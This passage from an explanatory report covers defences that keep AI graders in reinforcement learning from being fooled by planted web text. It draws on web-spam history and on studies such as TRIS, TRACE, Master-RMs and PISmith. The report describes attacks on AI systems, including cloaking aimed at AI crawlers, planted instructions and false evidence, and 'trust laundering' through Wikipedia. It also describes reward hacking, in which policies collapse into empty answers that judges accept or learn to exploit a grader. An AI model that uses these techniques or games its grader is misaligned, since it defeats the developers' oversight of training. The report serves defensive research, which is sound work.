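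To choose the seeds, Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked 31 million sites by how much of the web their links led to. Spam ranked near the top because spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of websites. The researchers discarded sites that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. Each seed needed an identifiable owner, such as a government body or a university, that controlled its contents.

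The method worked best at the top of the ranking. The five most trusted of 20 groups of sites contained virtually no spam, unlike the second-highest PageRank group. The benefit was smaller across the ten most trusted groups, where 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those ten groups also held only 55% of the good sites. Gyöngyi judged the sites himself, which the paper acknowledges could bias the results.

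A grader's search tool could drop pages with little trust, or the grader could prefer the more trusted page when two conflict. This suits the kettle example well, because the safety agency could be a seed, while the site with the false report about a cancelled recall probably has no links from reputable sites. But a trust score depends only on links, so it doesn't measure whether a particular claim is true.

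A related measure, spam mass, is the part of a page's PageRank that comes from spam. A program can estimate it by calculating the PageRank the page would have if only known good pages started with a share, then subtracting that from its actual PageRank. If no good page links to a spam farm, the farm's target page gets none of its PageRank from good pages, so its spam mass is 100% of its score. An honest page that no good page links to would also get 100%, so the measure is more useful for prominent pages. It fits graders poorly, because a false page about an obscure fact can reach a grader without being prominent.

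### Classifiers that read the page

Other defences use the page's own content. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) labelled 17,168 English pages by hand and found that 13.8% were spam. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not. Every sampled page with an average word length of ten letters was spam, because spammers ran keywords together. Repetition, measured by how far a page's text could be compressed, was the best single clue, but it identified only 27.9% of the spam.

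Combining the clues worked much better. The best classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 good ones. Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to keep adapting, but argued that an imperfect filter still succeeds if it makes spam more expensive to produce than genuine content.

Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, showed that such a filter could run on little computing power. Their program noted which four-character sequences appeared on a page and gave each one a weight learned from examples. An ordinary PC scored about 500 million pages in 48 hours.

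The researchers built one set of examples without labelling pages by hand. They ran 1,000 popular searches, assumed that spammers had targeted them, and counted the top ten results of each as spam. They took the good examples from the Open Directory. Given one spam page and one good page at random, the resulting filter scored the spam page as worse 88% of the time. Combining it with two other filters raised this to 95%.

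Spam filtering greatly improved some search results. In one simple search system, removing the 70% of pages with the worst spam scores raised the share of relevant results in the top ten from 8.4% to 44.2%. No system in the same evaluation had done better than 41% without the filter.

*Revisiting Spam Filtering in Web Search*, published by Gallagher, Mackenzie and Culpepper in 2018, found that filtering with the same spam scores could improve search results on a collection from 2009 but worsen them on one from 2012. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, filtering raised one system's result from 0.184 to 0.250 on the older collection. On the newer one, it lowered the result from 0.469 to 0.406 with one set of queries and from 0.229 to 0.168 with another. The older collection contained much of Wikipedia and other high-quality pages, which may have made filtering look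 better than it was. The paper advised against filtering either collection with these scores. A developer who borrows a spam filter for a grader would therefore need to test it on the pages the grader reads.

Even a well-matched filter would mainly remove mass-produced junk, which is worth doing because ordinary spam can distort grades too. But it would probably miss the false kettle report, which has a normal title, normal words and no unusual repetition. Similarly, the false evidence in *Fact2Fiction* got past a filter that looked for odd text because it was fluent.

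The trick with popular searches has a more promising counterpart. Developers could search for news that a recall has been cancelled when they know it is still in force. Any page that reports the cancellation is then false, whatever its style, and gives the developers a labelled example of the kind of page that could fool their grader.

### Comparing what different visitors see

A cloaked page shows different content to different visitors, so search companies fetch it under more than one identity and compare the copies. Innocent pages also change between visits, because of news or advertisements. *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005) therefore proposed comparing three copies instead of two. It estimated that 3% of one set of pages and 9% of another used some kind of cloaking, but only about a third of a hand-checked sample from the second set seemed intended to manipulate rankings.

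Wu and Davison added a classifier in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) to separate harmful cloaking from harmless differences. In their tests, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of all the deceptive pages.

Spammers learned to recognise the checks. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes pages that look harmless to anyone who opens the address directly but show spam to visitors who click through from search results. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues at Google obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers, priced from $167 to $13,188. One supplier charged $350 a year for a list of 54,166 network addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers, and updated it twice a day.

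Invernizzi and colleagues responded by fetching each page with 11 different browser profiles, over home, mobile and data-centre connections. Their system classified 95.5% of test pages correctly and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the innocent ones. Using it, they found that 11.7% of the top 100 results for searches that attract scams, such as those for weight-loss supplements, were cloaked against Google's crawler. Varying the connections matters because *PhishParrot* (2025) notes that phishing detectors lose accuracy when they keep visiting from the same known addresses.

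Cloaking now targets AI systems as well. In October 2025 the security company SPLX tested a website for an invented designer. According to CyberScoop, the site served AI crawlers a version full of negative commentary that human visitors did not see. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the method needs only a trivial check of the name a visiting program gives for itself. *A Whole New World* (2025) treats cloaking as a way to deliver planted instructions that AI agents read and people do not see.

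*FP-Agent* (2026) describes a new system in which AI programs sign their web requests cryptographically, so that sites can verify who is visiting. This helps site owners enforce their rules, but an attacker can also use the signature to recognise a grader and serve the poisoned page only to it.

For a grader, the check would mean fetching each important page again through an ordinary browser on another network, then ignoring any claim that appears in only one copy. The second fetch is particularly important for a grader like CaRR's, which reads the text that the policy's own tools received. If a site recognises the policy as an AI system and serves it a false page, the grader reads that false page too.

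A program can make a similar comparison within a single copy by rendering the page as a person would see it and discarding text that doesn't appear. This would have removed the false statements that Chen, Ren and colleagues hid in invisible parts of web pages. Neither comparison helps against the kettle report, because it is visible and the same for everyone.

### Taking away the reward

Search companies also tried to make spam less rewarding. In 2005 the largest search engines agreed to give no ranking credit to links marked with a tag called nofollow. Blog software could then add the tag to every link in readers' comments, so a spammer who filled a comment section gained no PageRank from it. The comments stayed online and people could still click the links.

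A grader could similarly read a forum thread for clues but refuse to count it as support for a claim. This is milder than the blocking that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried on research agents, because the grader keeps the information and can look for confirmation elsewhere. It requires software that can identify which parts of a page outsiders wrote, which is easy for a comment section and harder for a wiki.

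Search engines can go further and penalise spam pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues explain that when staff at a search company identify a spam page, the search engine stops crawling it and removes its content from the index. They call this process slow and expensive but critical. The penalty deters owners of valuable sites, but it has little effect on someone who has just bought a domain to spread one false claim.

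A policy in training could also receive a penalty, for example when a spot check shows that it cited a false page. How well this works depends on how training computes advantages. Suppose one rollout in eight cites such a page and gains 0.3 in reward, while the other seven have equal rewards. If the check misses the citation, that rollout's advantage is +2.65. If the check catches it and the penalty takes its reward below the others, its advantage is −2.65, however large the penalty. On average, training therefore discourages the citation only if the check catches more than half of the cases.

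When the other rewards in a group vary, a lower detection rate can be enough, because the undeserved gain stands out less. If the training program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a heavy penalty can make up for rare checks. With a detection rate of 10%, the policy is discouraged on average if each penalty leaves its reward more than 2.7 below the others. Developers who plan to rely on spot checks therefore have a reason to avoid the division.

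Spot checks need people. The assessors in the study by Cormack and colleagues judged 756 pages for spam in two hours and 20 minutes, or about 11 seconds each. People can spot junk at that speed, but to catch the kettle report, a checker would have to look up the agency's notice. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 2% of the rewarded rollouts in a training run depended on false pages, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

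Search companies also keep many ranking signals secret. Keeping a grader's rules secret would hinder an outsider more than it would hinder the policy, which learns from its rewards without knowing the rules.

### A false claim on a trusted site

Most of these defences assume that a site is either trustworthy or not. Stoner describes in a blog post how he got around that assumption by inventing a world championship in the card game *6 Nimmt!*. He registered a domain for about $12 and published a press release on it saying he had won the title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about it to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his own site. The work took about 20 minutes.

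He asked several language models with web search who the champion was, and reports that they named him. The post doesn't give a success rate, and the question was an easy target because there was no real championship whose results could contradict his claim. His Wikipedia edit stayed up from early 2025 until he published his account in 2026, when someone removed it within minutes of publication.

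Stoner calls this trust laundering. A reader sees two sources that agree, but one repeats the other, and the same person wrote both. The claim gains credibility from the trusted site's reputation, although nobody there checked it.

TrustRank would have helped only partly. His new domain had no reputation of its own, and Wikipedia marks its outgoing links with nofollow, so the citation should not have passed on any trust. But a grader can read the claim in the Wikipedia article, which keeps Wikipedia's high score, without visiting the new domain. The citation can still make the claim look well supported, even though the link has no ranking value.

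Gyöngyi and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2003. They left 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of their evaluation because so many people wrote for them that no single label fitted. They suggested scoring individual pages instead, but even that would fail here, since the *6 Nimmt!* article was mostly accurate, with only one false paragraph.

A grader has to take into account where a claim came from, and the independence check in the reward by Zhao and colleagues is a step toward that. It requires supporting sources to have separate origins, so an article that cites only the press release should count as the same source as the release. Stoner also suggests being suspicious of a Wikipedia passage that is recent, covers a little-read subject and cites only one newly registered site. A developer can check all three conditions automatically from the article's history and the domain's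 registration date. Using an older copy of Wikipedia is less reliable, because this edit lasted more than a year.

### True sources that a trust list leaves out

A trust list can also exclude the page that has the right answer. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites in the TrustRank study had no incoming links, so any that were not seeds got zero trust. A search engine loses little by ranking these sites low, because few people would have seen them anyway, but a grader that ignores them may reject a true answer for lack of support.

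Trust scores also favour the subjects that the seed set covers. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, give the example of a seed set with many sports pages and few about image processing. If a spammer tricks one sports site into linking to a spam page, that page could outrank a good page on image processing. They instead calculate trust separately for each topic and combine the scores, which reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank. They also warn that a spammer may take over an expired domain that is still in the seed set.

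Language causes a similar gap. Of the 1,000 sites in the evaluation sample, Gyöngyi could not judge 43, mostly East Asian, because he had no English translation. A developer who picks trusted sources for a grader will also tend to pick sources they can read.

These omissions do more harm in training than in search. Suppose the first reliable evidence of the kettle's loose handle comes from a small repair forum, months before the agency acts. A searcher who distrusts the top results can scroll down and find the forum. A grader limited to official sites will mark the true answer as unsupported every time, and the policy will learn to leave it out. An undecided verdict, with neither reward nor penalty, would limit the damage, but the policy would learn nothing from that question.

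### The evidence for graders so far

Only some of these ideas have a close counterpart in published work on graders, fact-checkers or research agents.

| Defence | Closest evidence from AI systems | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | The grader of Zhao and colleagues weighs sources by authority, though not by links | Whether it would resist planted pages |
| Content classifiers | He and colleagues tried filters on fact-checkers; grouping similar texts helped, but looking for odd text did not | How training would adapt to the filter |
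| Cloaking checks | SPLX showed that AI crawlers can receive a different page | Whether comparing copies would protect a grade |
| No credit for text that anyone can post | Research agents lost little measured quality when Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked user-written sites | How blocking or discounting would change grades |
| Independent origins | Zhao and colleagues built this check into a training reward | Whether it would catch copies disguised as separate reports |
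| Curated, frozen collection | Zhu and colleagues trained a model on local copies and got good results | What happens if false pages are already in the copies |

### A collection that the developer controls

A developer who trains a policy can choose what the grader may read, which is probably the strongest defence that search companies never had. The developer usually knows the questions in advance, whereas a search engine has to cover the whole web and answer questions nobody has asked before.

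Restricting search to a trusted source can keep out spam, but it can also exclude useful pages. In a study by Cormack and colleagues, one search system returned only Wikipedia articles. Without spam filtering, 35.2% of its top ten results were relevant, compared with an average of about 25% for all the systems. Filtering did not improve its results because there was little spam to remove. But a simple system that searched the whole collection reached 44.2% after filtering, so the open web contained useful pages that Wikipedia did not.

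Freezing the collection also makes corrections last. When a search engine removes a spam site, the owner can return under another name. But if a developer deletes a false page from a saved collection, nobody can put it back or add another during training.

A collection clean enough for ordinary search may not be clean enough for training, because the policy can keep looking for the spam that remains and gets far more feedback than a spammer on the live web.

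The training logs record which pages the rewarded rollouts cited, so the developer could have a program list the pages whose citations grow fastest during training and have a person check those first. Gyöngyi and colleagues made a similar choice when they sampled extra sites with high PageRank, since errors there would affect the most searches. Some of the listed pages will be good sources, but the list should also include any false page that the policy has learned to exploit.

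A frozen collection of saved pages suits questions whose answers no longer change. If the agency really did cancel the kettle recall in May, a grader using pages saved in April would penalize every correct answer until someone updated the collection.

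## How can a grader be built to resist planted text?

A grader that checks current facts can't work only from pages saved long ago, so some planted text will probably reach it. Developers can filter what it reads, train it to judge more carefully, and check its verdicts during training. Researchers have tested most of these defences on systems that answer questions or carry out tasks, and only a few on graders.

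### Filtering the retrieved passages

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the search tool and the model. It has three layers:

1. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a different model from the one behind the search. It sorts the passages into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
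2. The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards any passage that opens with a near copy of the question. Attackers often put the question there so that a search will find the passage.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, then reads each passage separately. It discards a passage that strongly contradicts its own answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a genuine change. If it is unsure, it keeps the passage.

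The third layer is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. Munir and colleagues tested this arrangement on 100 questions from each of three standard sets. They planted five passages per question, the search returned 50 passages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers.

| Question set | Planted answer given, no filter | Planted answer given, with filter | Correct under attack, no filter | Correct under attack, with filter | Correct with no attack |
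|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

The second layer, the simplest check, provided most of the benefit. On Natural Questions, it alone cut the attack success rate from 67% to 4%. But an attacker can get past it by rewording the copied question, which barely affects how the passage ranks in a search. With the first two layers in place, attacks using reworded passages still succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA.

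Running the third layer on every question lowered the 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. For a training run of 53,600 rollouts, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, this would add about 240 to 280 hours if the checks ran one after another, but many of them could run at the same time.

Graders often read fewer passages than this filter needs. When the search returned only five, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the filter, because a program can't group so few passages reliably. The filter worked well with ten or more passages. The verifier in *Train for Truth* reads eight, which wasn't tested.

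The third layer also depends on what the model learned in training. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, the layer made no judgements. This failure is safe, since the layer discarded none of the 50 genuine passages, but it means the layer can't help with a recent product recall. The false kettle report would probably pass the other two layers as well, because it is on the same subject as the agency's notice and doesn't open with a copy of a question.

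### Tracing the words behind an answer

Another approach looks for the words that push a model toward its answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, call their version TRACE. It scores each token in a retrieved document by

I(i) = ‖∂ log P(s | x) / ∂xᵢ‖.

Here x is the model's representation of the document, xᵢ is the list of numbers for the i-th token, and s is a stock phrase that introduces an answer. The score measures how much a tiny change to xᵢ would change the probability that the model produces s.

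TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in several documents. Then it replaces s with each phrase and recalculates the scores. If the same influential words still recur across documents, TRACE raises an alarm. Those words are often the attacker's chosen answer, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

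The researchers tested TRACE on six small open models. They planted five documents per question and had the search return five, so planted text could fill everything the model read. In later tests with three of the models, TRACE at a balanced setting caught 88% of poisoned searches and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones. On two of those models, a check took little more than a second.

A false-alarm rate of 13% is high if poisoning is rare. If one grading in 100 involved planted text, TRACE would raise about 15 false alarms for each correct one. Its developers therefore recommend it only for choosing which cases to examine more closely.

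TRACE also raises more false alarms when genuine sources agree. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. This is a problem because a grader is supposed to look for that kind of agreement. TRACE can't determine whether a consensus is true, and its developers have not tested it on true-or-false verdicts, which many graders give. They also didn't design it to catch a single false page, like the kettle report.

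### Putting the sources to a vote

A grader could treat each of five retrieved passages as a vote and go with the majority. If each passage is planted with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a planted majority is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The terms cover three, four and five planted passages. Searches don't draw passages at random from a collection. In the *Fact2Fiction* experiments, planted texts made up 1% of the collection but 65% of what one fact-checker retrieved. With p = 0.65, P is about 76%. If the passages had been drawn at random, p would have been 0.01 and P about 0.001%.

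Even this calculation is idealised, because planted passages aren't retrieved independently. Passages written for one claim match the same queries, so one search may return five of them and the next none. An attacker who can guess the query needs only three of the top five results. Three pages could take those places whether the collection holds 800 documents or 21 million, so a large majority of unplanted pages elsewhere on the web gives no protection.

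Many genuine passages also add no vote because they don't mention the claim. For an obscure fact, this may be true of most of the results, and two planted pages could outvote the only genuine page that mentions it.

An attacker can also concentrate planted texts on a decisive sub-question. The attack on the fact-checker InFact planted a quarter of the passages and reversed nearly half of the verdicts, though at that share the formula gives a planted majority only about 10% of the time. InFact doesn't take a vote, but an attacker could win a vote on such a sub-question in the same way.

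Voting works better when a few planted passages are spread among many genuine ones. Munir and colleagues also tested RobustRAG, an earlier method in which the model reads each passage separately and the final answer uses only keywords that enough passages support. With five planted passages for every 50 retrieved, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell to 2%. RobustRAG answered 63% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the TRIS filter.

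This method works less well on HotpotQA, because its answers combine facts from different passages. Accuracy there fell to 5% in the main test, although it was 67% in a smaller test with a lower threshold. RobustRAG also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, which would add noticeable compute for a developer grading tens of thousands of rollouts.

### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

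Developers now train models to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in web pages, emails or files. They publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table compares some of Anthropic's models, using figures from its system cards as reported by *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

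| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 agent scenarios from Gray Swan, one attempt each | Claude Opus 4.6: about 18% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.1% |
| Coding tasks, with an attacker that adapts | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released with Fable 5, had the best result at the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the system card for reporting such declines quietly under a reassuring headline.

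Attack success rates can also vary widely between settings, so a single percentage can mislead. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%.

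Repeated attempts matter because training gives a policy many chances to fool the grader. If a policy planted an instruction in each of 53,600 rollouts and the grader followed 0.1% of those instructions, about 54 rollouts would earn undeserved rewards. Most policies will never try this, but training would reinforce any attempt that succeeded.

These models also faced orders to do something harmful, such as taking an action the user never requested. A request for a higher mark is harder to notice because giving marks is the grader's job. Subramanian's tests of the newest graders are encouraging on this point, since a planted note hardly ever changed the verdicts of the best ones.

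Such training does much less against planted evidence. It teaches a model to treat a web page as information, not as a source of orders. The false kettle report contains no orders, so a model that treats it as information is behaving as its developers intended. This fits the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Flash accepted hidden false statements far more often than it followed hidden commands.

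### Hardening the judge itself

Developers can also train a grader on examples of the answers that fool it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a failed training run in which the policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short, generic opening, such as a heading for a solution that never followed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these openings even though it had the correct answers for comparison.

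Other judges made the same mistake. The researchers tried ten empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

Two judges called Master-RMs were trained to reject empty answers. Their training data combined an existing set of 160,000 graded answers with 20,000 new examples labelled wrong. To make each new example, a model wrote a new solution to a question from the existing set, and only the first sentence was kept. The judges accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty answers used to test them, although none of those answers had appeared in the training data. The smaller judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

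Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then searched for new strings that judges wrongly accept. They used the judges' own predictions of likely text, so a policy might plausibly write these strings during training. For 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the set, a Master-RM judge accepted at least one string in place of the whole answer. None of the strings fooled that judge when the researchers appended them to real but incorrect solutions.

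They also trained policies on two sets of mathematics problems, with ten runs per set. With an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, the policy collapsed into false passes in five runs on one set and three on the other. With a version of the judge that they had trained on the new strings, none of the 20 runs collapsed. This is some of the most direct evidence that hardening a grader can protect a policy, though it covers only text the policy writes, not text the grader looks up.

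A developer could apply the same method to planted pages. The training examples would be questions with known answers, each with a false page among the search results and the correct verdict as the label. Yang and colleagues improved search agents with similar examples, but a grader trained this way might learn to recognise the style of the planted pages in its training data and miss pages written differently.

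### Prompts, models and panels

Some defences need no training. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* introduces RobustJudge, a program for comparing attacks and defences on language-model judges. The table shows results for judges of machine translations, where attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time without a defence. Normal function means the share of honest answers let through for the two detectors, and how well honest answers kept their usual scores for the other defences.

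| Defence | Attack success rate | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Discarding text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Asking a language model to spot attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Marking where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the judge's instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The last two are popular because they need no extra model calls, but here they did nothing to stop attacks. The language-model detector needed one extra call per answer and had the best balance, but it still rejected a third of the honest answers, which would be a serious loss in training.

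The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often an attack succeeded. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with one common prompt and 96.3% with another. The researchers then improved a prompt by changing one component at a time and keeping the changes that made the judge more resistant, which reduced the rate to 14.2%. They had tuned the prompt on a different model, using only one attack and one pair of languages, so developers may be able to get a similar benefit with little tuning.

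Choosing a specialised judge is a less dependable defence. Across seven attacks, the success rate was roughly 75%, about the same against models trained for judging as against general ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that such training usually makes judges more robust on its set of difficult comparisons. The findings are compatible because a judge can be consistent on answers that contain no attack and still be easy to attack.

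A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each get 20% of answers wrong independently, their majority verdict is wrong on only 10.4%. Asking one model several times doesn't provide that independence. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues had a small judge reason through each case and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of empty answers it accepted rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. For a larger judge, the share fell, but only from 66.8% to 50.9%.

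Mixing models from different developers is more promising against odd answers. In tests by Li, Wu and Liu, strings that nearly always fooled one specialised judge fooled another less than 4% of the time. But even a varied panel may agree on the wrong verdict if all the judges read the same false kettle report, so they would also need different sources.

### Checks during the training run

A developer can mix in questions whose answers are known but hidden from the grader. Li, Wu and Liu measured something similar, which they call judge precision:

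precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Precision is the share of rewarded answers that are correct. If precision on questions with known answers falls while the average reward rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the grader. With 400 rewarded answers and a precision of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a drop to 80% would be much larger than sampling error.

Unlike in an outcome gate, the known answers here don't affect the rewards, and a small sample is enough. But the sample has to resemble the rest of the training. Developers won't learn from history questions that false pages about product recalls are earning rewards. They could therefore plant a few false pages of their own for the questions with known answers and see whether the policy starts to cite them.

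Simpler signs, such as answer length, reveal only crude failures. In the collapsed run that Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting model. A policy that had learned to look for pages that raise its score would still write long, normal answers with citations.

A second grader that reads different sources is a more direct check on poisoned pages. In the kettle example, one grader might search the live web while the other reads only the safety agency's notices. The first would pass the false answer and the second would fail it, and a person could then investigate. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the training program should leave the question out, so that an attacker can't suppress a true answer by causing a dispute.

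Running the second grader on every answer would roughly double the cost of grading, so a developer might run it only on a sample or on answers that earned unusually high rewards. None of the experiments described here tests this arrangement. Its value would depend on how separate the sources are, since two search tools can return the same planted page.

Developers can also keep the grader's explanations for their own review and withhold them from the policy, since such explanations helped the attacker in *Fact2Fiction*. But a score alone can still guide an attacker. The RobustJudge researchers attacked an Alibaba grading service that returned only scores. Using the scores to rewrite a flawed answer did not reliably raise its score, but adding long, irrelevant text to the rewritten answer sometimes did. This was a single case, and the scores went down as well as up.

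### Testing against an attacker that learns

A defence can look almost perfect until someone trains an attacker against it. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write planted instructions. The attacking model saw only the defended model's output and earned a reward of 1 when the defended model obeyed them and 0 when it didn't.

Most early attempts fail against a strong defence, so the attacker has little to learn from. PISmith therefore encourages variety while successes are rare and gives extra weight to the few attempts that work. The researchers trained it on 100 examples from one set of questions and tested it on 13 sets. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist planted instructions.

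| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | Average success rate on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Fixed, handwritten instructions | 4% to 7% |
| Instructions refined separately for each case | 11% to 21% |
| Ordinary group-relative training | 5% |
| PISmith | 87% |

A developer who had tried only the handwritten instructions would have concluded that the defence worked. The results were similar for GPT-5-nano in a test of single actions by AI agents, where handwritten attacks never succeeded but PISmith succeeded 95% of the time. In a more realistic test with several steps, PISmith succeeded on 24% of single attempts, or 52% after more varied training.

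Yin and colleagues also tried PISmith on seven other defences. Those that left the model useful for ordinary tasks were easy to beat, and the more resistant ones also blocked a lot of harmless text. A developer testing a grader should therefore report both its accuracy on honest answers and its resistance to attack. PISmith covers only planted instructions, so the developer should also test the grader with false evidence.

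Like this attacker, a policy in training adjusts its behaviour to whatever earns a reward. But it usually lacks PISmith's special adjustments, and ordinary training without them achieved only 5% in the table. A defence that blocks nearly every early attempt might therefore work against a policy that finds an attack by chance, even if it would fail against a determined attacker. The defence offers less protection if the policy can gain a little at a time, for example by citing slightly more favourable pages, because the policy then doesn't have to wait for a rare success.
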